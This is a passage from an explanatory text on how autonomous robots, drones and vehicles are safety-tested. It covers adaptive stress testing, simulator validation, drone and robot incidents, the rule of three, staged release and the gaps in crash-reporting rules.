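The delay in the first row is calculated for the single lane with 600 cars an hour. After two minutes, 20 cars are waiting. If they can then leave at 1,800 an hour while others keep arriving, the queue takes another minute to clear. It averages 10 cars over the three minutes, so the total delay is 30 car-minutes. To measure this in a simulator, the team runs the scene twice with the same arrivals, once with the machine and once without.

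The team should list delays to emergency vehicles separately from the total, because one extra minute for an ambulance may be more serious than 30 minutes shared among 30 drivers. Contact force is the least reliable of these measurements in simulation because simulators often calculate brief impacts poorly. A physical test with a force sensor measures it better.

### Searching for the most likely failure

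Random variation wastes most runs on scenes in which nothing goes wrong. In adaptive stress testing, a second piece of learning software, the adversary, chooses the disturbances instead. These can be sensor errors, gusts of wind or the movements of pedestrians and other vehicles. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the goal as finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

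maximise p(x₀)·p(x₁)·…·p(xₙ), provided the run ends in a failure

Here p(xₜ) is the probability density of the disturbance at step t. Lee and colleagues include this term because they want to find the failures that are most likely to occur. Without it the search would be too easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the machine's lane at the last moment.

The adversary learns by reinforcement, like the robot with the vase. At each step it receives a reward of log p(xₜ). Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so a likelier sequence receives a higher total. The adversary also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise, it loses points in proportion to how far it was from causing one, which helps it learn from near misses.

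Suppose a robot collides with someone if its position errors over four steps add up to four standard deviations. For normally distributed errors, an error of z standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by z²/2. One error of four standard deviations therefore lowers it by 8, while four errors of one standard deviation lower it by 2 in total. The four smaller errors are e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so the adversary learns to make small errors that persist.

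Like the method of Lee and colleagues, the calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Low sun or a dirty lens can push several readings in the same direction, which makes persistent errors more common than calculated.

The adversary works without information about the internals of the software it attacks. It only has to control the simulator's random numbers and receive data on whether a failure occurred, how close the run came to one and how likely the disturbances were. An outside assessor could therefore use the method without the maker's source code. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, and reported the near misses they found to its developers. They also describe a variant that searches for cases where a new version of a system fails but an older version does not.

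In most published uses, the failure is a collision, but the method works with any event. For the hospital robot, the failure could be an emergency team having to wait more than five seconds. The adversary would vary the trolleys, the lifts and the time of the call, and a run in which the team waited four seconds would count as close to a failure.

### A test on a commercial truck

Researchers had mostly demonstrated such searches on simple driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on a commercial planner from the trucking company Torc Robotics, which employs some of the team. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of a truck on a highway while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. The standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 metre plus 2%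 of the distance, so 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead.

The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random errors, while the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of random runs. After 1,000 training runs, the adaptive stress test caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The second method generates many error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the car, trains on those and repeats. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

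The 94.6% measures how good the adversary became and doesn't estimate how often the truck would crash. It also depends on the penalty for runs without a collision. When Warner and colleagues lowered that penalty from 10,000 to 500, the adversary's success fell from 96% to 45%, but the error sequences it found were more likely. The nine collisions from the second method were far more likely than the typical collision from the stress test, with an average log-density of −1,491 against −2,870. They may well be more useful than the other 284 to an engineer deciding what to repair.

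In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) also noticed that adaptive stress testing often found the same types of failure, as well as failures that nobody could have avoided. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced more varied failures. Warner and colleagues grouped the failures that the stress test found and identified three patterns. In this scene, errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors.

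Their way of separating avoidable from unavoidable collisions is less convincing. They called four of the nine unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake at more than 7 m/s², beyond its physical limit, and blamed the planner for the other five. But the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, whereas the time to collision had already dropped below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact. A collision can also become unavoidable in the last quarter of a second because the planner reacted too late.

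In this experiment, a run failed only if the truck hit a nearby vehicle. A run would have counted as a success even if the truck had avoided the car by braking so hard that it forced the drivers behind it into emergency braking.

### Comparing a simulator with reality

To check a simulator, engineers run a scene on a test track, reproduce it in the simulator and compare the measurements they intend to rely on. They should use runs that nobody used to tune the simulator.

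A simulated robot can stop at close to the real robot's average distance from a person and still fail to reproduce the stops that frighten or hurt people. Suppose a real robot stops 52 centimetres from a dummy on average, with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, while the simulated robot stops at 60 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the distances are normally distributed, the real robot comes closer than 40 centimetres in about 7% of its stops, and the simulated one practically never does.

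The length of a simulator's time step can affect whether it detects a collision. At 10 metres per second and ten steps a second, a drone half a metre long moves one metre per step, so a crude simulator could show it passing through a cable without registering a contact. Finer simulators avoid such errors but take longer to run. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched for failures in a low-fidelity simulator, then used them to guide the search in a high-fidelity one. This took far fewer high-fidelity steps than searching the high-fidelity simulator from the start. A failure that appears in both simulators still needs to be tested on a track, because both may share a mistaken assumption about the sensors.

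In a simulation, how people behave is harder to check than how brakes work. Engineers can compare simulated people with video of real pedestrians and drivers, preferably filmed near the machine, because its presence can change how people act.

### From dead hedgehogs to dummies

On a track, engineers replace people and animals with stand-ins, such as foam pedestrians on moving platforms. A good stand-in shares the properties of the original that the machine's sensors detect and those that determine the injury. Research on robotic lawn mowers shows that identifying those properties takes a lot of work.

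Robotic mowers can run at night, when hedgehogs look for food, and a frightened hedgehog may curl up instead of fleeing. In 2021 the Danish biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues reported tests of 18 mowers on dead hedgehogs. Every mower had to touch a carcass to detect it, and none detected young animals weighing less than 200 grams. Some mowers cut the carcasses badly, while others consistently left them undamaged. Mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive did less damage.

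A later study by Rasmussen's group tested 19 mowers. With one exception, the mowers again detected hedgehogs only by touch. Taller carcasses were less likely to be damaged, perhaps because the mower's body pushes a tall animal aside before the blades reach it. This time, none of the technical features examined predicted injury, so a buyer can't rely on the features from the 2021 study. Frozen and thawed carcasses gave similar results, which suggests that a dummy doesn't have to imitate soft flesh exactly.

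A carcass can't show how a living animal would behave, so the group also put 50 live hedgehogs in front of an approaching mower that had been made harmless. The animals positioned themselves in seven ways, so a test with only curled-up dummies would miss some realistic encounters.

The group used this work to design a standard safety test with hedgehog dummies, which laboratories can repeat without collecting carcasses. The researchers hoped the test would be used to approve mowers, but publishing it did not require any manufacturer to use it.

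If a mower recognises animals by camera, its manufacturer could train the software on pictures of the standard dummy, and the mower might then stop for the dummy but not for a muddy hedgehog in long grass. A tester could check for this by varying the dummy's colour, posture and surroundings without telling the manufacturer how. Owners can avoid most encounters with hedgehogs more simply, by mowing only in daylight.

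### A cart, a second drone and an unplanned take-off

Staged trials can include equipment as well as living things. On 21 February 2025, at the airport in Pendleton, Oregon, Amazon tested Safe Contingent Land, a function that lands its MK30 delivery drone when the drone can't continue its flight. The MK30 weighs up to 37 kilograms. Staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and while the MK30 hovered there, another employee flew a commercial drone above it.

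The MK30 detected the drone and descended, as it should, but struck the cart on the way down and came to rest beside it. It then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes these events in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. Nobody was hurt, but the MK30's fuselage and upper wing struts were substantially damaged. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident.

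Neither obstacle alone would have produced this result, because the MK30 could have stayed in the air to avoid the cart or landed on clear ground to avoid the second drone. In the trial, it had to avoid the drone above and the cart below at the same time. The same problem could arise when a bird or another drone passes over a garden with a table in it.

The unplanned take-off may be the more important finding, because a customer or technician may walk up to a drone lying on the lawn. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, followed by a loss of control, but did not explain why the drone climbed again after it had stopped. If a repair only improves the drone's detection of carts, the drone could take off again the next time it touches something.

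According to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, Amazon routinely stages difficulties such as obstructed landing zones and fog. Such trials should allow for the machine misbehaving after the planned part ends. At Pendleton, this would mean nobody approaches the drone until its motors have lost power, and the second pilot also stays out of its way.

### When the test equipment disturbs the robot

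The equipment that holds a machine during a trial can provoke dangerous movements. In a video that spread in May 2025, a humanoid robot hanging from a stand suddenly thrashes its arms and legs beside two people. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* identifies the robot as probably an H1 from the Chinese maker Unitree. The H1 weighs 47 kilograms, and its joints can produce 360 newton metres of torque. At the end of a 0.8-metre leg, that torque produces a force of 450 newtons, more than twice the contact limit that Fan and colleagues used in their simulated tasks.

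The popular explanation is that the rope tied to the robot's head made its balance software register a fall and try to correct it. New Atlas traced this idea to a YouTube channel and had no confirmation from Unitree. heise online's *Malfunction* describes an error in the code as more likely and suggests that the engineers had not prepared the test area well enough. The cause of the May incident remains unknown.

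Better evidence for this kind of failure comes from an accident two months later at REK, a company that stages robot fights. One of its robots thrashed while hanging from a small crane until the crane fell over. REK's Cix Liv wrote that the team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A policy is the learned rule that turns sensor readings into movements. Liv was in a position to know, but Futurism leaves open whether the video was a publicity stunt, and Ngo (2025) reports in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that nobody had independently verified it. The two reports also disagree on the model, which Futurism thinks was a Unitree G1 and Ngo calls an H1.

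The instructions for the H1 fit Liv's account. The *Unitree H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the German distributor, tells operators to start the robot while it hangs from a frame, lower it until its feet touch the ground and its body is stable, and only then switch on its walking mode. They remove the rope last.

The way developers train these robots may explain why the order matters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains that developers use many simulations to teach a neural network how to turn feedback into movements, including those that keep the robot balanced. If the simulated robot always stands on a floor, pushing with a leg always shifts its body. When a real robot is hanging, the same push may not shift its body as expected, and the controller may respond by pushing harder. This mechanism is plausible, but neither company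 has published data that would confirm it.

The harness that protects the robot from a fall could injure the people beside it. A team can reduce this danger by including the harness in its simulations, blocking the walking mode until sensors in both feet detect the ground, and keeping people out of reach of the robot's limbs and of a falling crane.

### What the Tolleson assessment examined

A machine that does well on a test site can still face different conditions where customers live. In November 2024, Amazon began delivering with MK30 drones from Tolleson, a city west of Phoenix, Arizona. That month the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its review of the plan, *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024).

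Amazon proposed up to 469 flights a day, or about 171,000 a year, from a site 400 metres from the nearest residential neighbourhood. The FAA examined noise, visual effects, wildlife, parks and historic places. It consulted the federal wildlife service about four protected birds, invited about 30 tribal governments to comment, and recorded that Amazon would keep drones 2,000 feet (610 metres) from any bald eagle nest in use. It did not analyse some subjects in detail, including air quality, water and light emissions. It concluded that the flights would have no significant effect on the human environment.

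This was a review under environmental law. The FAA has a separate duty to consider whether such flights affect aviation safety, so the favourable result did not show that the drones would avoid obstacles. Still, before the first delivery, the assessment dealt with several side effects that an engineer might overlook. An eagle's nest stays in place for a breeding season, long enough for someone to map it, but a map made in advance may miss a mobile crane, which can go up in half an hour.

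### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane about two kilometres from Amazon's site. The times come from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an independent database's copies of the NTSB's records:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at a building site |
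| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves Amazon's site |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Nobody was hurt in the Amazon drone collision with a crane, though a battery caught fire. Amazon's crews normally scanned the area in the morning and again around midday. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crane went up after the morning scan. During that scan it was already at the building site, folded on its truck, so a crew looking for tall objects had nothing to report. A phone call to the building site could have revealed that a crane was about to go up.

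More frequent scans would shorten the time a new obstacle goes unnoticed, but not eliminate it. If crews scan at 7 a.m. and noon, a crane that goes up at a random moment between the two scans goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. If 469 flights are spread evenly over 12 hours, about 98 drones take off in those two and a half hours, some of them towards the crane. Hourly scans would reduce that number to about 20.

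Official notices might not have helped either. US rules generally require builders to notify the FAA of structures and cranes above 200 feet (61 metres). The crane's operator estimated its height at 197.3 feet, just under the limit. The drones' planned route was at about 200 feet, which by these figures would have cleared the crane by less than a metre. The operator estimated that the drones hit at 150 to 165 feet, but the drones recorded about 200 feet shortly before. Either one of these heights is wrong by 10 metres or more, or the drones descended just before they hit.

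The second collision was easier to prevent, because the second drone took off about seven minutes after the first one hit the crane. If Amazon had stopped all departures on that route as soon as a drone disappeared without explanation, the second would have stayed on the ground, even if nobody knew about the crane. The NTSB's records don't show when Amazon's staff learned of the first collision. The crane operator felt the impact at once and stopped work, but was still examining the damage when the next drone arrived.

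As of August 2026, the records gave the facts of both collisions but no probable cause. Amazon reached its own conclusion within a day. A spokesman said that, after an internal review, the company was sure neither the drones nor their supporting technology had been at fault, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. Amazon resumed flights in Arizona two days after the collisions and added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, as CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* also reports.

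A drone that works as designed and still flies into a crane in daylight, with ten miles of visibility, has a functional insufficiency, even if the spokesman is right that nothing in the drones was broken. Amazon's remedy relies on people spotting the crane, and the company announced no change to the drones or to how it halts flights after a loss.

Later accidents involved smaller and more permanent obstacles. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports that an MK30 touched a cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, and that another crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, the following February. In Huntington Woods, Michigan, an MK30 hit a thin fibre-optic cable as it climbed away from a delivery, and damaged a neighbour's garage. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link coordinates drone traffic, told WXYZ that some places "aren't mapped well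 enough" and suggested better detection on the drone (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). The NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, according to WOWO's *NTSB gathering information after Amazon delivery drone crashes onto Michigan garage*.

Thin cables are hard for cameras to detect. At 20 metres, a cable one centimetre thick is only about 0.6 pixels wide in the image from a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across 90 degrees. Someone standing in the garden could easily point out the cable, but Amazon delivers nearly 6,000 packages a day, and each new address is another site to check. A check also goes out of date when a telephone company strings a new line.

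## How much trial evidence rare effects require, and what incident records show

Suppose Amazon had flown 1,000 trial deliveries without hitting a cable before opening its drone service. Drones that hit a cable once in 500 deliveries on average would still have a 13.5% chance of completing those trials without a hit. At nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, the service would hit about 12 cables daily.

### The rule of three

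A short calculation shows what a clean run proves. If every trial has the same probability p of an event and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no event in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand deliveries without an incident show with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below 3 in 1,000, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that.

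Starship's delivery robots make 100,000 road crossings a day, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* (2025). To show that some harmful event happens less than once in 10 million crossings, the fleet needs 30 million crossings without one, which takes 300 days. If events do occur, it takes longer:

| Events seen | Crossings needed | Days |
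|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 300 |
| 1 | 47 million | 474 |
| 2 | 63 million | 630 |
| 3 | 78 million | 775 |

A robot that beats the target can also fail such a trial by bad luck. If its true rate is one in 30 million, three times better than the target, the chance of 30 million clean crossings is only 37%. The robot has to be about 13 times better than the target to have an 80% chance of passing.

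Starship has 2,700 robots on the road, each making about 37 crossings a day. At that rate per robot, a maker testing 20 robots before release would need 111 years to collect this evidence.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that crossings are independent, but robots with the same software may all misjudge the same junction on the same foggy evening. If crossings succeed or fail together in groups of ten, 30 million crossings amount to only 3 million independent trials, and the bound rises to one in a million.

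The software must also stay the same. If Starship updated it every month, each version would complete about 3 million crossings, which is again only enough for a bound of one in a million. Crossings from different months can be added together only if the updates didn't affect how the robots cross roads.

The rate of dangerous crossings can also change with conditions. Suppose they all happen in the dark beside a lit billboard, and one crossing in 1,000 takes place in those conditions. If the company expands to a city where one in 100 does, the overall rate rises tenfold with the same robot. A local record can also prove little. At the Tallinn crossing where a bus hit a Starship robot, 4,000 crossings without incident only put the rate below about one in 1,300. If 100 of them took place in the dark with the billboard lit, the upper bound for those conditions is 3%.

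The rule also assumes that somebody notices every event, which is often untrue of side effects. If staff learn of a share d of the events, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n·d)

If Starship learned of only one in ten passenger falls on buses that brake for its robots, 30 million crossings without a reported fall would show only that such falls happen less than once in a million crossings.

### RAND's calculation

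In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety*. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before release.

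Commercial fleets have since made such distances practical. If 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day at the same speed, they cover 275 million miles in about a year. But they drive those miles among the people the evidence is supposed to protect. RAND could take its target from national statistics on deaths, but a team studying blocked ambulances would first have to find out how often human drivers block them.

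### Near misses as a substitute

Engineers can get an answer sooner by counting a more common event that can lead to the rare one. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 ends in a collision. To keep collisions below one in 10 million crossings, near misses must stay below one in 10,000. Showing that requires 30,000 crossings without a near miss, which the 20 test robots could complete in about six weeks instead of 111 years.

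The saving depends on the ratio of 1,000 near misses to one collision. If that ratio comes from 2,000 near misses and two collisions, it is very uncertain, because two observed collisions are compatible with an average of up to 6.3 in trials of the same length. The real ratio could be about 320 to one, and the robots could collide three times as often as the team thinks.

Near misses are a valid proxy for harm only if data that include actual harm have established the ratio between the two for a similar machine in similar surroundings. They must also arise in the same way as the harm. A robot that crosses on red makes a bus brake, which can injure passengers whether or not the bus hits the robot, so red-light crossings are a sensible proxy for injuries on buses. Collisions are a poor proxy for delayed ambulances, because a stationary car can cause a long delay without hitting anything.

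The ratio must also hold when the design changes. If developers train a robot to keep more distance from cars, near misses may fall because the robot stops in the middle of the road more often. The proxy then improves, but drivers behind the robot have to brake harder. A team can check for this after each change by measuring the effects on others directly, at least in a sample of cases.

### Weighted simulation

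A simulator can produce rare conditions on demand. Suppose a robot meets a dark crossing with a lit billboard once in 10,000 crossings. The team simulates 10,000 crossings, all in these conditions, and the robot crosses on red in 50 of them. To get the rate for ordinary operation, the team multiplies the result by how rare the conditions are:

50/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 2 million

Without this weighting, the team would need about 100 million simulated crossings to see 50 failures. Statisticians call the method importance sampling, and it works for any mixture of conditions if each run counts in proportion to its real probability.

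The weight has to come from real-world data, though. If robots meet the billboard once in 1,000 crossings, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and more runs won't correct the error. The estimate also leaves out failures in conditions nobody simulated, so it is better understood as one known danger's contribution to the robot's failure rate than as the total.

### Release in stages

A maker can also accept that some evidence will come after release, and limit the harm while collecting it. The company starts with a few machines and expands only if they meet a target fixed in advance:

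| Stage | Clean crossings required | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| A person walks beside each robot | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Staff watch a small fleet remotely | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Full fleet | 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

If the robot causes harm once in 1,000 crossings, it will cause about three harmful events on average in the first stage and have only a 5% chance of passing. If a fleet the size of Starship's used this robot immediately, it would cause 100 such events a day.

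The stopping rule must also prevent a maker from restarting the count after each event by making a trivial change. Otherwise, a robot that should fail gets a new 5% chance of passing with each attempt, and after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. Someone outside the project should therefore decide whether a repair is substantial enough to justify a restart.

Regulators already use limited releases. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to commercially operate robotaxis that don't meet certain federal vehicle standards. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The conditions described in Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) let NHTSA issue operational authorisations that expand as the software matures. This is more flexible than a single approval, but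 it works as a stopping rule only if NHTSA and Zoox agree beforehand which events would halt the expansion.

Small stages are also a poor test for effects that depend on fleet size. A pilot with 50 robotaxis would probably not have overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in a blackout. To test for such effects, a company has to simulate the next stage's load before it expands.

### What American companies must report

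Staged release and near-miss ratios both depend on reliable records of what machines do in service. In the United States, the main federal record for driverless cars comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 and that now applies to 106 companies. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. In May 2026 the agency applied to renew the paperwork approval that the order needs, without changing the requirements. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) also announces a plan to turn those requirements into a regulation.

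A company must report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The report is due within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. Reports of crashes with only property damage are due by the 15th of the following month. Driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, fall under nearly the same five-day rule but not the monthly one.

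The order covers some harm to outsiders well. A crash counts even if the automated car touched nothing, as long as its steering, braking or other behaviour allegedly contributed to another vehicle's impact. The company must also act on unverified allegations, including those in news reports. But there must be a physical impact somewhere, which leads to these results for a driverless car:

| Event | Report required |
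|---|---|
| Another driver swerves to avoid the car, hits a wall and goes to hospital | Yes, within five days |
| The car knocks over a $300 bollard | Yes, in the monthly report |
| Another car bumps the stationary driverless car and causes $500 of damage | No |
| A bus brakes hard for the car without touching it, and a standing passenger breaks a hip | Probably not |
| The car blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes | No |

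The bus case may not be reportable, because the passenger hits the floor of the bus, which is hard to read as an impact between a vehicle and "another road user" or property. The ambulance case clearly would not be reportable, even if the patient died, because there was no crash, whereas the bollard case would require a report.

### Near misses, mileage and the reporting burden

Several organisations and individuals asked NHTSA to change its crash-reporting order in 2026. NHTSA replied that reports of near misses would add to the burden on companies. It also declined to collect mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Investigators can request the mileage when a crash looks suspicious.

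Reporting every near miss individually could take too much work. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated vehicles a year and estimates that each report takes two hours. If there were 1,000 near misses for each crash, reporting them all at that rate would take nearly 11 million hours a year.

The objection that reporting takes too much work is much weaker for mileage. If 67 companies each spent two hours a month compiling their totals, they would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8%, to the 19,208 hours that NHTSA already expects. Without mileage, a company with 100 crashes in 10 million miles looks worse than one with 20 crashes in a million, although the second crashes twice as often per mile.

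In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to collect data on mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as reports of unplanned stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles. They mainly criticized Tesla, accusing it of comparing its own airbag-deployment crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Crashes that require towing include many milder ones, so the comparison would favor Tesla even if both counts were accurate.

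NHTSA also learns about incidents that don't involve a crash from complaints and news reports, and it can act on them, as its July 2026 letter on blocked ambulances shows. But a regulator that depends on complaints can't tell whether interference is becoming more common or people are reporting more of it.

The crash reports also have errors and gaps. NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that companies have confused automated driving with driver assistance in earlier reports. Companies may also claim confidentiality for some of the most useful details for studying side effects: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash.

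State records can be incomplete too. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that Waymo had told California's motor vehicle department about running over a vacuum cleaner and colliding with a raccoon, but not about a six-car crash in January 2025 that killed a person in another car and damaged the Waymo. In one case, The Frisc could not tell whether a car was being tested or in normal service, a distinction that may explain some of the differences in what was reported.

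### Broken bus shelters in the OECD's monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about harm from AI. One entry, *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage*, covers delivery robots that shattered glass panels in Chicago and in Valence without hurting anyone. A monitor like this can therefore pick up minor damage by machines that NHTSA's order was not written for, but only if a journalist covers it. Broken glass is easy to photograph, while a patient's late arrival at hospital may be recorded only in the ambulance service's files.

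The entry lists the type of harm (economic or property damage), the affected party (government) and the industries involved. It doesn't give the number of robots, trips or kilometres, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. It also combines events in two cities, which would mislead anyone who counted each entry as one accident.

Software wrote part of the entry, which states the cause more confidently than its evidence supports. The summary gives failures in the robots' navigation as the cause, while the explanation of why the event counts as an incident mentions only an "alleged" collision by a single robot. A navigation failure is plausible, but a robot could also hit a shelter because a wheel jammed or someone pushed it. The entry is useful for finding cases, but an engineer would then have to look for the operator's or the city's own account.

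### One blackout, many counts

The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 shows how much the numbers depend on what people count. The AI Incident Database, another public collection of news reports, files it as one incident, with articles such as the San Francisco Chronicle's *Waymo explains why robotaxis stalled during San Francisco blackout* (2025) attached. Other counts of the same evening, from the city's transportation authority and from Wilkins (2026), in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*, are much higher:

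| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars that directly hindered emergency services | at least 3 | SFCTA |
| Calls from the city's emergency department to Waymo | 31 | Wilkins |
| Times workers had to fetch a car | at least 63 | SFCTA |
| Stalls at dark junctions or in traffic lanes | more than 1,500 | SFCTA |

Wilkins cites a similar figure from the magazine Fast Company of nearly 1,600 separate stoppages. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* puts Waymo's fleet in the city at 800 to 1,000 cars, so even if every car stalled, at least 500 of the 1,500 stalls were repeats. The larger figures must therefore count stops, not cars.

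Fast Company obtained its data from the city's Traffic Management Center, whose staff first logged complaints about "unplanned stops" by driverless cars. Complaints increased after Waymo phased out safety staff in its cars in June 2024, and the city created a separate category for them. Such a log contains only reported stops. On an ordinary day it may include nearly all of the worst ones, because an angry driver or a tram operator calls. During a blackout people have more urgent things to report, so the log is likely to miss the largest share of stops when the most stops occur.

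Waymo could probably settle the matter, since it can track its own cars. At a hearing of California's utilities commission in January 2026, its representative Jack Stoddard conceded a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders. He declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. A competitor would seem to gain little from a list of when and where cars blocked a public street, though Waymo may have good commercial reasons to hide how its assistance centre works.

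### A record that could measure side effects

A useful record would start from what happened to other people, whether or not anything collided. An entry for an obstructed ambulance might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | Ambulance with a patient on board could not pass |
| Duration | 6 minutes, from 18:42 to 18:48 |
| Contact | None |
| Machine's state | Waiting for remote assistance |
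| Conditions | Dark, traffic lights out, within operating conditions |
| Software version | 14.2 |
| How the operator learned of it | Call from the ambulance crew |
| What ended it | Worker drove the car away |
| Exposure that month | 1 million miles, 50 encounters with emergency vehicles on call |

Each effect's definition needs a threshold, because a count of stops longer than two minutes can't be compared with a count of stops longer than ten. Exposure also has to be measured in a unit that suits the effect. If the fleet in the example blocked two ambulances that month, its rate would be two per million miles, which looks rare. It would also have blocked 4% of the emergency vehicles it encountered, which better describes how the software handles them. Operators could report frequent minor effects, such as hard braking by the car behind, as monthly totals instead of filing thousands of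 forms.

No single party has all of this information. The ambulance service knows how late its crew was, and the operator has the software version and the mileage. If both keep lists, a regulator can match the entries by time and place and use the overlap to estimate how many incidents neither list includes, as with two teams of hazard analysts. If the city lists 40 obstructions, the operator lists 60, and 30 are on both lists, at least about ten probably went unrecorded.

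## What carries over from the certification of physical products

Records of blocked ambulances reveal harm only after it has happened, whereas certification is supposed to prevent harm by checking a product before it goes on sale. Engineers have long certified cranes, kettles and hospital beds by testing a sample. This method works for a robot with a learned controller only if the assumptions behind it also hold for that robot.

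### What testing a sample assumes

Suppose a maker wants to sell a hospital bed that lifts patients of up to 200 kilograms. An engineer loads one bed with 300 kilograms, raises and lowers it thousands of times and looks for cracks. If there are none, the maker sells thousands of beds. This step from one bed to thousands relies on assumptions that hold well for steel:

| Assumption | Hospital bed | Learned controller |
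|---|---|---|
| Every unit matches the sample | Factory checks keep steel and welds within tolerance | Software copies are identical, but cameras and buildings differ |
| Engineers can find the worst case | Full load at full height | No scene is reliably the hardest |
| Margins behave smoothly | A bed that holds 300 kg also holds 200 | A controller may handle a hard scene and fail in an easier one |
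| Failures have known rates | Suppliers have measured how motors and switches wear | The error rate changes with the place |
| The design stays fixed | Nobody alters the frame after sale | The maker can send new software overnight |

Software can be copied more exactly than steel parts can be made, but the cameras that supply its input differ from one machine to the next. If a technician tilts a camera two degrees too far down, the software will place an object ten metres away 35 centimetres too high.

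The stress in a bed frame rises with the load, so one test at the heaviest load covers all lighter ones. Nobody can rank street scenes by difficulty in the same way. Starship thinks the lack of oncoming traffic may have contributed to its robot crossing on a red light in Tallinn, yet a tester would probably count a road without traffic as the easy case. If ten features of a scene each have two extreme values, there are 1,024 combinations of extremes to test, and the controller may still fail at values in between.

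A bridge that carries trucks will also carry a bicycle, but an AI controller that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice can make an image-recognition network name the wrong object. A controller that detects a pedestrian at 30 metres in the rain may therefore miss one at 25 metres.

Failure rates are just as hard to transfer. The standard ISO 13849-1 sorts safety-related control systems into performance levels. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a camera network misses one person in 10,000 and the robot meets ten people an hour, the network misses someone every 1,000 hours, a thousand times as often as level d allows. Many of those misses would be harmless. The miss rate also holds only for buildings like the one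 where it was measured.

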